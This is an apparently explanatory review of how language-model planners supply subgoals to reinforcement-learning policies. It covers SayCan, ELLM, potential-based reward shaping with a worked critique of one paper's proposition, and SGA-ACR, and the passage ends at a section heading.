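# Language models that set subgoals for reinforcement-learning policies: how the guidance is connected and where it fails

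## How a language-model planner is joined to a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. This suits problems such as steering a robot arm or playing a video game, where nobody can write down the right move for every situation. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a request in plain words into a sensible series of steps. Since about 2022, researchers have been combining the two. A language model, the *planner*, receives a text description of the situation and proposes intermediate aims, or *subgoals*, such as "collect wood". An ordered list of subgoals is a *plan*. A smaller and much faster program, the *executor*, chooses the action at every step and is usually trained with reinforcement learning.

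*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) illustrates the case for joining a planner to an executor with a household request to bring the mug from the kitchen counter, rinsing it first if it is dirty. An executor alone has almost nothing to learn from, because the only reward comes when the mug arrives, and random movement will hardly ever get that far. A planner alone produces a good list of steps (go to the kitchen, locate the mug, inspect it, rinse it if necessary, return) but cannot carry them out, because it has no information about how many small movements it takes to cross the hallway and no way to recover from a failed grasp.

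### The parts of reinforcement learning

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes the standard setup. At each time step, the learning program, called the agent, receives the *state*, a description of its surroundings, and picks an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The reward on the next step counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ².

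The *value function* gives the total that a policy can expect from a given state:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over chance, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards to come. The related function Q(s, a) gives the same total when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. In an example from Hounwanou and colleagues, a start state leads to a middle state, which leads to the end, and only the last move earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the middle state is worth 1 and the start is worth 0.9. If the chain took fifty moves instead of two, the start would be worth 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. Until the agent has reached the end at least once, no state in the chain looks better than any other. This is why long tasks with a single final reward are hard to learn and why a list of intermediate aims is attractive.

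Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, distinguishes the true state of the world from the observation the agent receives, and notes that many treatments assume the two are the same. A language-model planner is further removed from the true state because it works from a *state description*, a few lines of text that a translator program writes about the state. Anything the translator leaves out cannot influence the plan.

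### Policies that take a goal, and options

An ordinary policy is built for one goal. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a|s, g), takes the current goal g as a second input, so it can act differently in the same state. An agent standing between a tree and a river goes to the tree if its goal is "collect wood" and to the river if its goal is "drink". *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and notes that such policies need not belong to a hierarchy, since the goal can come from any source. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) extended value functions in the same way, to V(s, g), so that one network could estimate long-term reward for many goals and generalise to unseen pairs of state and goal.

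Subgoals written in language are easy to feed to a policy. Hounwanou and colleagues pass each subgoal through a ready-made sentence encoder, which turns it into 384 numbers, and append these to the executor's encoding of the state. The encoder accepts any sentence, however, including subgoals that the executor has never practised or that the environment does not allow. The researchers also gave a 14-billion-parameter model 20 tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, and compared its plans with subgoals they had written by hand. The model's plans covered 54.8% of the hand-written subgoals and averaged eight subgoals each, of which 5.3 matched nothing on the researchers' list. The grading counted shared words, so some of the unmatched subgoals are probably paraphrases, but an executor that has practised only one wording may also fail on paraphrases.

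The system also needs a *completion check* to decide when a subgoal is finished. This can be a signal from the game, a small trained classifier, or another call to the language model. In a trial run on a six-by-six grid with a locked door, Hounwanou and colleagues found that their check and their planner did not use the same vocabulary. If the check cannot match the planner's wording, the executor keeps working on a subgoal it may have already finished.

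Unlike a goal alone, an *option* specifies where it makes sense and when to give up on it. Sutton and colleagues introduced the concept in 1999. An option is a skill that runs for many steps, and it has three parts: a start set, which contains the states in which the agent may begin it; a policy, which chooses actions while it runs; and a *termination rule*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the start set contains only states with a door present, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination rule ends the option once the door is open. A termination rule can also end an option that has run too long without success.

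*Commitment* means keeping to a subgoal or plan until a stated condition ends it. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent never does worse than it would by finishing every option if it checks at each step whether choosing again is worth more than continuing, and drops the current option when it is. It does strictly better from any state where such a switch can occur. In their navigation example, each option is a controller that drives to a landmark. Travelling from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, and leaving options early to cut corners reduced this to 474, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

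The proof that interruption helps needs correct values for every option, and a language model that picks subgoals does not provide them. To get the benefit of interruption, a designer has to estimate these values some other way or find a substitute. Sutton and colleagues also showed how to train an option towards a subgoal by attaching a bonus to the states where the option should end, but they took the subgoals as given. Language models are one way to supply them.

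### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

SayCan is the best-known early system to join a language-model planner to learned policies, and researchers still used it as a baseline in 2026. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built it at Google for a one-armed wheeled robot working in an office kitchen, and described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

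A language model can propose steps that a robot cannot carry out. When told about a spilled drink, it may well suggest a vacuum cleaner, whether or not there is one in the room. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge", instead of letting it write freely. Each skill's usefulness score is the probability that the model assigns to its label as the next step of the answer. A second score comes from a value function for each skill. If a skill earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, its value in a state is its probability of succeeding from there.

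SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product. Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a failed skill makes no progress on the request and a successful one makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot is facing an empty counter when the request about the spill arrives. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a usefulness of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. Because no sponge is in view, the value function gives the first a 0.1 chance of success and the second 0.9. SayCan multiplies the scores to get 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Using the language score alone, it would have tried to pick up a sponge that was not in view. When the skill ends, SayCan adds its label to the prompt and scores the whole list again, repeating this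 until "done" scores highest.

The raw values for picking up objects ran from about 0.2, when the skill was impossible, to about 0.5, when it succeeded, so the team rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They fixed the score for putting an object down at 1.0, reasoning that the language model already puts this step after a pick. Reinforcement learning had a smaller role than the outline suggests. It supplied the value function for picking, but the arm movements for picking came from a policy that imitated human operators, who recorded 68,000 demonstrations over eleven months, and hand-written planners did the driving and placing.

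Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions. Three people judged each attempt, and it counted as a success if at least two of them said it was. They scored whether the plan used the right skills separately from whether the robot carried out the instruction.

| Version | Right plan | Task done |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Language score only, no value functions | 67% | – |
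| Model writes freely, nearest skill substituted | 74% | – |
| No language model, instruction goes straight to the imitation policy | – | 0% |
| No language model, nearest known command substituted | – | 9% |

The paper's introduction says that the value functions nearly double performance, but its table shows a more modest gain, with planning failures falling by about half, from 33% to 16%. The gain was largest on eleven instructions that started from unusual situations, such as with the can already in the gripper, where the share of correct plans rose from 18% to 64%. The groups are small, and each instruction in this one accounts for nine percentage points.

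The gap between the two columns measures a different weakness, the robot's failure to carry out correct plans. The gap was 10 points in the mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and 21 in the real one. In a later test with drawers, the plans for all 21 requests were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them. It failed mostly because it did not open the drawer far enough or close it fully.

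SayCan's design also limits how well it responds to failed skills. The language model scores each skill using the instruction and the skills already chosen, and the current state enters only through the value functions. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. Ahn and colleagues list slow or absent reactions to such failures among the system's limitations. A follow-up, Inner Monologue, fed the outcome of each skill back to the model as text.

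Robotics has since moved somewhat away from this division of labour. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, covers both skill selection by language models and vision–language–action policies, in which one network maps camera images and instructions to robot actions.

### Four ways to connect a subgoal to the executor

Picking from a list of skills is one of four connections in common use.

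- **Skill choice.** The planner names one entry in a fixed list of trained skills, as in SayCan, and that skill's policy takes over until it ends.
- **Policy input.** The subgoal goes into the executor's input beside the state, as with the 384 numbers of Hounwanou and colleagues.
- **Reward.** During training the executor earns extra reward, a *shaping reward*, for progress towards the subgoal.
- **Action mask.** The subgoal determines which actions a filter removes from the executor's choice, or, in the softer version of Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, which actions become less likely.

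When the subgoal is only an input and the reward is the same whatever the subgoal, nothing in training requires the executor to use the plan, and it may learn to ignore it. With a strict mask, if the planner wrongly rules out the one action that would work, the executor cannot take it, however much reward that action has earned. Nourzad and Joe-Wong's penalty avoids this because it is bounded, so it makes an action less likely without ruling it out. Policy networks typically give each action a score and convert the scores to probabilities. If two actions are at 50% each, lowering one score by 1 reduces that action's probability to about 27%, and training can still raise it again.

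The connections also differ in when they need the planner. A shaping reward is used only in training, so an executor that does not take the subgoal as an input can run without the planner afterwards. The other connections require subgoals while the executor is acting, so the planner's speed also matters.

### Two clocks

The executor takes one action per environment step, but the planner's response time is not tied to these steps. Each call to the planner is a *query*. The *query interval*, H, is the number of steps between one query and the next. The *latency*, L, is the time from sending a query to receiving the plan, measured in steps.

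Suppose the executor keeps acting while it waits for a plan. Queries are sent every H steps, and each plan arrives L steps after its query. Each plan is based on the state at the time of the query, so it is already L steps old when it arrives. The executor follows it until the next plan arrives H steps later, so the age of the plan it is following ranges from L to L + H steps and averages L + H/2.

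With steps of 0.1 seconds, a latency of 40 steps and a query every 50 steps, the executor has no plan for the first 40 steps of the episode. After that, it follows a plan based on the state of the world 40 to 90 steps (4 to 9 seconds) earlier.

A simulator can hide the planner's delay. If it freezes during the query, the plan arrives at the same simulated time as the query was sent, so its age ranges from 0 to H steps (0 to 50 in the example) and the delay doesn't affect the success rate. The inference procedure that Hounwanou and colleagues publish works this way, since the environment takes no step until the planner has answered. The median wait for a plan in their test was about 58 seconds, which would have been 577 steps at 0.1 seconds per step if the environment had kept running.

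Querying the planner more often has limited benefit because each plan is still 40 steps old when it arrives. Cutting the interval from 50 steps to 10 lowers a plan's maximum age from 90 steps to 50, but it requires five times as many queries, with four in progress at any moment. If the system can handle only one query at a time, the interval cannot be shorter than the 40-step latency, so plan age ranges from 40 to 80 steps at best. A planner four times as fast, queried every 50 steps, gives a range of 10 to 60 steps.

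A plan becomes *stale* when the state has changed enough to make it wrong, and how soon that happens depends on the world and on how specific the subgoal is. "Collect wood" is still valid after ninety steps in a forest where the trees stay put, but the position of a rolling cup is out of date almost at once. Gao and colleagues make the same point about robots, whose bodies and surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation. They conclude that slow planning can coexist with fast correction of movement as long as the two remain consistent. This favours planners that set general subgoals and leave the positions to the executor.

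Hounwanou and colleagues query the language model at fixed intervals and also when the executor has spent a set number of steps, B, on a subgoal without completing it. If the environment keeps running during a query, an impossible subgoal takes up B steps before the query is sent and L more before the answer arrives, unless a scheduled query comes earlier. With B = 30 and L = 40, that is 70 steps, or seven seconds. Lowering B shortens the wait but risks abandoning subgoals that are merely slow.

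## ELLM and reward shaping: paying the policy for reaching subgoals

Of the four ways to connect a subgoal to the executor, extra reward requires the least from the planner, which can be removed once training ends. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs"), an early system of this kind designed to teach an agent useful behaviour before it has a task. Older methods for that stage reward the agent for novelty, such as reaching states it has not seen or cannot predict. In a large world most novelty is useless, and the moving leaves of a tree can supply it endlessly. ELLM instead rewards the agent for doing things that a language model suggests in the current situation.

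### From a suggested goal to a reward

The main tests took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. Crafter normally has one "do" action whose effect depends on what the player is facing. Du and colleagues replaced it with pairs of verb and noun, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and made nonsense such as "drink skeleton" possible. At each training step, ELLM works as follows:

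1. A captioner, a program with access to the simulator's internal state, lists the kinds of object in view, what the agent carries and whether it is, say, hungry. For example, there may be water, grass, a cow and a diamond in view, with the agent facing the grass.
2. The planner (Codex, an OpenAI model) receives this text, a list of verbs and two worked examples. It returns goals such as "drink water", "chop grass" and "attack cow".
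3. ELLM deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The executor acts, and a second captioner describes what happened, for instance "chop grass".
5. A sentence encoder turns this caption and each goal into lists of numbers, and ELLM measures how closely each pair points in the same direction (the cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match). If the best match exceeds a threshold, the executor earns that similarity as its reward. Otherwise it earns nothing.

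The fifth step checks whether the executor has completed a suggested goal and rewards it for doing so. The executor receives no other reward during pretraining. Du and colleagues also tried giving the executor the suggested goals as input, but found no significant gain during pretraining. They suspect that the executor can infer from the scene what will be rewarded.

Querying the planner at every step of a five-million-step run would take 27 hours at 0.02 seconds per query and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues therefore stored and reused the answers, and by the end of the project their runs made almost no new queries. Coarse state descriptions make reuse easier. The Crafter captioner, for example, lists kinds of object without counting them, so many different states produce the same text.

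### Results in Crafter and Housekeep

Du and colleagues measured exploration by the number of different Crafter achievements, such as placing a crafting table, that an agent unlocked per episode. ELLM agents reached about six. Three methods that rewarded only novelty stayed below three, and an "oracle" that received exact rewards for every sensible goal reached nine. These figures are averages over five training runs in a simplified version of the game, with weaker enemies and tables that needed fewer materials. The methods ranked the same without these simplifications.

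The researchers also sorted the planner's suggestions by quality and checked which kinds earned rewards:

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | make path | 5.0% | 0% |

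The agent never gets a reward for impossible goals, because it can't complete them in Crafter. It can still be rewarded for pointless goals such as "attack plant", because it only has to try the action in front of the right object. About a third of all rewards went to such goals.

Some of the planner's common sense came from the researchers, whose two worked examples contained six of the ten good actions that earned the agents rewards. In a preliminary test, they cut the prompt to a single example with two goals and added longer instructions. The share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, but pretraining performance held up. An executor can evidently still learn with a planner that is wrong most of the time, provided that the wrong goals rarely earn rewards.

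Du and colleagues then gave the pretrained agents seven Crafter tasks, with a reward only for the task itself. Continuing to train the same network worked badly because agents often unlearned everything useful early on, including walking around and interacting with objects. The researchers think this happened because the new task gave rewards much less often than the suggested goals had, so the agent's usual actions looked worse than expected and it dropped them. Training a new agent from scratch and replacing half of its random exploratory moves with actions from the old policy worked better. With that method, ELLM was the only approach with some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely between runs.

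Housekeep, the second test, is a simulated home in which a robot puts misplaced objects where people would expect them. Du and colleagues used four one-room scenes with five objects each, and asked a different OpenAI model a yes-or-no question about every pairing of object and place. The robot earned reward for picking up an object from a place the model had not approved and for putting one in a place it had. ELLM outperformed the alternatives during pretraining in three of the four scenes. Its lead was largest in the two scenes where the model recognised 85.7% and 87.5% of the correct places, compared with 50% and 66.7% in the other two. Because each object has only a few correct places, one wrong "no" can remove most of the reward for tidying it. Some of the model's errors are a matter of taste. For example, it approved the living-room table for a vase, but Housekeep's answer key does not.

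### Where ELLM goes wrong

In Crafter, the planner's suggestions never included making a wood pickaxe. The agent gets no reward for reaching a goal that was not suggested, and it cannot mine stone without a pickaxe, so one gap in the planner's knowledge blocks everything that depends on the pickaxe. Du and colleagues call this a permanent obstacle to learning the skill. Their proposed remedies include adding a novelty reward to ELLM's and giving the planner feedback about past achievements.

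Captioning errors can also make ELLM give the wrong rewards. The main results rely on captioners that read the simulator's state and never misdescribe an event. Du and colleagues also trained a replacement for the second captioner on 847 human captions and 900 synthetic ones, and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5 because people phrase things in many ways. This version missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed "chop grass" every time, because the human captions mentioned the result (a sapling) instead of the action. It also gave rewards for things that had not happened. Chopping a tree often earned the reward for chopping grass too, since the two goals share a word. ELLM performed worse with the learned captioner, but the drop was smaller than these errors might suggest.

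*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) contains similar evidence from Crafter, MiniGrid and the game Montezuma's Revenge. Similarity scores stayed high even when the researchers altered the pairing of instruction and behaviour, and in their simulations false rewards did more harm than missing ones. This is plausible because false rewards reinforce the wrong behaviour, whereas an agent that misses a reward can still find the right behaviour by exploring.

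When Du and colleagues let the ELLM agent collect the reward for the same goal more than once per episode, it learned a few easy goals and repeated them, even with perfect captions.

### How a bonus changes the best policy

ELLM keeps its subgoal rewards separate from the task's own reward, so a bad subgoal wastes exploration but doesn't change the objective the agent is later trained on. If a method adds the subgoal reward to the task reward instead, the agent maximises the sum, and the policy with the highest sum may not be the best one for the task.

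In a standard bicycle example, presented in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so riding forward and back gains 1 each time, without limit, and the best policy is never to arrive. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened to a simulated cyclist, which rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

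Rewarding each subgoal only once stops the policy from circling back to collect the same bonus, but the bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy can take one of two routes. The direct route earns the task's reward of 1 on its second step, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. The detour completes a subgoal on its first step and earns the reward of 1 on its fourth, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Any one-time bonus above 0.171 for the subgoal makes the detour the better choice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewards that a language model writes: a one-time milestone bonus can still change which course of action is best, and a bonus on every step can encourage the policy to delay the end of the episode.

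Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward in 1999 that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ(s), which is high for promising states. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent gains by moving to a better state and pays by moving to a worse one. In the bicycle example, without discounting, a move towards the goal earns 3 and a move away loses 3. Riding forward and back now costs 2 in total, which is what it cost before anyone added a bonus.

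The guarantee comes from a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over two steps from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does the potential of every intermediate state on a longer route. If the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero and the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every route from the same start, so it cannot change which route is best, even if the potentials are completely wrong. Good potentials do make learning faster, and the ideal choice is the value function of the best policy, which shows at each step whether the agent has made progress.

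Most reinforcement-learning training uses episodes that end, so the last term does not shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. Entering the first gives γ × 1,000 and entering the second gives 100 + γ × 10, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1, even though its reward is 0. The fix is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when the episode runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that don't end there.

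Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potentials still cancel if they change while the agent learns, as long as each state is counted with the potential it had when the agent visited it. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) depends on both results because it keeps improving its potentials throughout training.

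### A guarantee that fails when the subgoal switches

This looks ideal for language models, whose scores nobody can fully trust. Hounwanou and colleagues apply it to the planner and executor together. They define a *goal-augmented decision process*, in which the state is a pair (s, g) made up of the environment's state and the current subgoal. The environment changes s as usual, and g moves to the next subgoal when the completion check fires. The language model receives s and g and scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing g. That score, multiplied by a constant c, is the potential Φ(s, g). The extra reward is

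F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Their Proposition 4.1 states that for any bounded Φ and any rule for moving from subgoal to subgoal, every policy that is best with this extra reward is also best for the original task. The proof applies the 1999 theorem to the pairs (s, g). They present this guarantee as an advantage over systems such as Text2Reward and Eureka, in which the language model writes the reward function freely.

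The theorem, however, needs the potential of the pair that the agent arrives in. If the move completes the subgoal, that pair is (s′, g′), where g′ is the new subgoal, but the formula uses the old g on both sides. Suppose the subgoal switches from "old" to "new" in state s_m, after m steps. The step into s_m contributes +γᵐΦ(s_m, old) to the sum, and the step out of it contributes −γᵐΦ(s_m, new). These no longer cancel, and what remains is

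γᵐ [Φ(s_m, old) − Φ(s_m, new)]

The remainder depends on where and when the agent triggers the switch, so it can change which policy is best.

The two routes above show this. For a given subgoal, let Φ be 1 in the state where that subgoal is complete and 0 everywhere else. Completing the subgoal on the first step of the detour earns γ × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The subgoal then switches, so the next step starts from a potential of 0 and no later step cancels the 0.9. If the next state's potential uses the new subgoal, the first step earns γ × 0 − 0 = 0.

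| Reward the agent maximises | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| With F as published (old subgoal on both sides) | 0.9 | 1.629 |
| With the next state scored under the new subgoal | 0.9 | 0.729 |

The proposition is therefore false as stated. The detour earns the higher return whenever the completed subgoal scores above 0.19, so a counterexample does not require an extreme potential.

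The remainder will usually be positive, because a subgoal scores close to 1 when it is completed and the next one scores lower. The published formula thus amounts to a bonus for each finished subgoal, which potential-based shaping was supposed to replace. A plan with more subgoals also gives more reward, and this planner tends to produce many. Because new plans switch subgoals too, an executor that has almost finished one can let its step budget run out and, if the replacement scores lower, keep the difference as reward.

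Hounwanou and colleagues support the proposition with a numerical check, but it could not have revealed the error because it has no subgoals, so each state's potential never changes. The check uses three states in a row, two actions and four sets of potentials, some of them 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward, and the best policy is the same under all four. One of its results also shows Grześ's problem on a small scale. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy's value falls from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The remaining 0.81 is the final state's potential, discounted over two steps. It does not change which policy is best here because the check has only one final state.

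The repair takes one change of order. The published procedure computes the extra reward first and then runs the completion check. Running the check first, along with any replanning, and then using

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

makes the sum cancel again, by the original theorem for pairs and by Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials. The final state still needs a potential of zero. With both corrections, Hounwanou and colleagues' main claim holds: the language model's scores can be arbitrarily wrong, and the completion check can fire by mistake, without changing the best policy. Both can still slow learning down, as the researchers acknowledge about the scores.

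The repaired formula has a drawback during learning. When the agent picks up the key, the potential drops from nearly 1 to the current score for "open the door", so the agent is penalized for the step that completes a subgoal. Potentials that count finished subgoals avoid this. Klassen's slides describe one from the 1999 work, for a grid in which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before reaching the goal. The state records how many flags the agent has, and the potential is based on an estimate of the steps remaining, so it rises with each flag.

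*STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the same purpose but learns from recorded data. The model lists the subgoals in order and supplies a function that assigns each state to a stage k of the list. The potential is −(t/T)(1/k), where t is the current step and T is the maximum episode length. Each state's potential uses that state's own stage, as the repair requires. At step 50 of 100, with γ = 0.99, moving from stage 1 to stage 2 adds a reward of about 0.25, while staying in stage 1 gives a penalty of about 0.005. The same advance at step 5 adds only about 0.02, so the signal is weakest for quick progress at the start. Gu and colleagues report faster learning and higher success rates than earlier methods on two grid worlds and two simulated mazes, even when the subgoal order is partly wrong.

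### When the completion check does not recognise the plan

All these formulas require a way to detect when a subgoal is complete. Detection failed in Hounwanou and colleagues' trial on DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Their completion check looked for fixed phrases such as "pick up" followed by an object, or "unlock the door", but the planner wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall", which matched none of them. The system never advanced past a subgoal in three training runs of 30,000 steps each.

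The researchers had already seen signs of this in a separate audit of the planner. Its lists were more than twice as long as the hand-written ones, which averaged about 3.6 subgoals. Most of the extra entries were small movements, such as turning to face a wall, where the researchers had written "go to the key".

On DoorKey, the combined system had a 9.3% success rate, against 28.1% for an executor trained without a planner, but these results are weak evidence about either approach. The ranges for the two overlap, one lucky run accounts for much of the plain executor's lead, and the task usually takes about 500,000 steps to learn. The experiment also doesn't test Proposition 4.1 or the potentials, because the researchers had switched off the extra reward. Scoring progress takes about two calls to the language model per step, which would have meant weeks of computing on their hardware.

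A designer can loosen the check, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Asking the language model whether the subgoal is complete would handle any wording but require a query on every step. ELLM's similarity score also tolerates paraphrase and takes little compute, but it rewards the subgoal "chop grass" when the agent has chopped a tree. Keyword matching misses real successes. With either similarity scores or keyword matching, it helps to restrict what the planner may write, as ELLM's prompt does with its list of valid verbs.

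The level of detail in the subgoals also affects learning. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, had a language model propose several subgoal lists for DoorKey and trained an agent with each. The best list had three entries (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal). With it, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with a five-entry list that added "navigate to key" and "navigate to door". A vision–language model compares the current image with each of the three subgoals and picks the closest match, so the check always uses the planner's wording. Choosing a list this way requires a training run for every candidate.

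## SGA-ACR: a plan fed into the policy and renewed on a schedule

Unlike ELLM, SGA-ACR needs its planner for as long as the agent acts, because the policy takes the current plan as an input. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, tested the system in Crafter, the game Du and colleagues had used for ELLM. The name stands for "Subgoal Graph-Augmented Actor-Critic-Refiner". The graph holds the system's knowledge of the game, and actor, critic and refiner are the three roles its language model plays.

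### Crafter and its score

Hafner designed Crafter (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021) to test many abilities in one fast game. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells and lasts until the player dies or 10,000 steps have passed. The agent sees a small image of the nine-by-seven cells around the player, with the inventory underneath. The player has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive, and more zombies appear at night.

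The game has 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wood pickaxe made at a table. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point it gains and minus 0.1 for each one it loses.

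Hafner allows each method one million steps and records the percentage of training episodes, sᵢ, in which the agent unlocked achievement i. The score is a geometric mean of these percentages, with 1 added to each so that a single zero does not wipe out the result:

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

The formula gives more weight to gains on rare, difficult achievements. Finding a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% raises 1 + S by about 3.2%, while collecting wood in 95% of episodes instead of 90% raises it by about 0.24%. But agents train on the reward, so the method with the highest score may not earn the highest reward. Human experts score 50.5.

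### From the game's source code to a plan

Before training starts, a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads Hafner's paper and part of the game's code. It extracts 22 subgoals, which match the achievements almost one for one, and lists what each requires and changes. These requirements form a graph. Making a wood sword requires both wood and a table, while fighting a zombie requires either a wood or a stone sword. The model also writes notes on the objects in the game. Fan and colleagues found that the graph agreed with the game's rules and that the notes covered 86% of the objects. The notes omit arrows, paths and lava, which they consider unimportant for planning. However, lava kills the player, so the executor has to learn to avoid it without help from the plan.

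During training a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, writes the plans in up to three calls:

1. The *actor* receives a text description of the player's surroundings and inventory, the notes on visible objects, the graph written out as text, and the achievements still missing. It proposes three candidate plans of three subgoals each.
2. The *critic* receives the requirements of every subgoal in those plans, compares them with the player's state, and ranks the plans. It also outputs a yes or no on whether the best plan needs changing.
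3. If the answer is yes, the *refiner* writes a final plan from the candidates and the critic's comments. Otherwise the top-ranked plan goes ahead unchanged.

In one published example the player has a stone pickaxe and six pieces of coal and can see iron, but has no wood or furnace. The actor's first plan is to collect iron, make an iron pickaxe and make an iron sword. The critic marks the last two steps as infeasible, and the refiner replaces the plan with "defeat skeleton, place furnace, collect iron".

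A sentence encoder converts the final plan into an input for the policy, as in the work of Hounwanou and colleagues. It encodes all three subgoals together, so the encoding stays the same when the executor finishes the first one. The executor has to work out from the image how far along the plan it is.

### When a new plan arrives

The system queries the planner every H = 100 steps, or sooner if the executor has completed all three subgoals. A run of one million steps therefore needs at least 10,000 plans and 20,000 calls to the language model, since each plan takes one actor call and one critic call. The game pauses while the planner runs, so a plan is never more than 100 steps old.

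The early query happens only when all three subgoals are complete, so one impossible subgoal keeps the plan in place until the next multiple of 100 steps. Conversely, if the executor finishes a plan at step 195, the replacement lasts only five steps before the scheduled query produces another. Fan and colleagues report results only for the 100-step interval, so their experiments don't show whether it is a good choice.

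### The tracker and its bonus

A set of fixed rules, the *tracker*, decides when a subgoal is complete. It compares the text descriptions of two consecutive steps and checks whether the changes match what a subgoal in the current plan should produce. The planner may choose only from a fixed list of subgoal names, which avoids the vocabulary mismatch that stopped Hounwanou and colleagues' system. The tracker can still make mistakes. For example, a zombie that walks out of view disappears from the description just as a dead one does, so the result depends on how precisely the language model described the expected changes.

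The executor earns a bonus of 0.2 the first time it completes each subgoal in a plan. The earlier example of the direct route and the detour shows that a one-time bonus can change the best policy, contrary to what Fan and colleagues argue. Here the executor can also earn the bonus again with each new plan, so completing two plans of easy subgoals earns 1.2, more than the reward for one new achievement. Limiting the bonus to the first completion does help in practice, since the standard version scored 17.6 and a version that rewarded every repetition scored 15.5.

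The tracker also gives the planner a success rate for each subgoal, which is the number of times the executor achieved it divided by the number of times a plan included it. The rate appears beside the subgoal in the text of the graph. The planner is supposed to favour subgoals with high rates and so move from easy subgoals to hard ones as the executor improves.

An earlier system, *AdaRefiner* (Zhang and Lu, 2023), feeds the executor's progress back in a different way. It places a small language model between the game and GPT-4, which sets the subgoals. After each plan, the system computes a *comprehension score*, which measures how similar the text of the subgoals is to a text record of what the agent did. The small model takes this score and the state as input and writes advice for GPT-4, whose subgoals then go into the policy's input. The researchers periodically retrain the small model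 on its own earlier advice, paired with the scores that followed. Removing the comprehension score cut AdaRefiner's result after five million steps from 28.2 to 13.4.

### The scores against plain reinforcement learning

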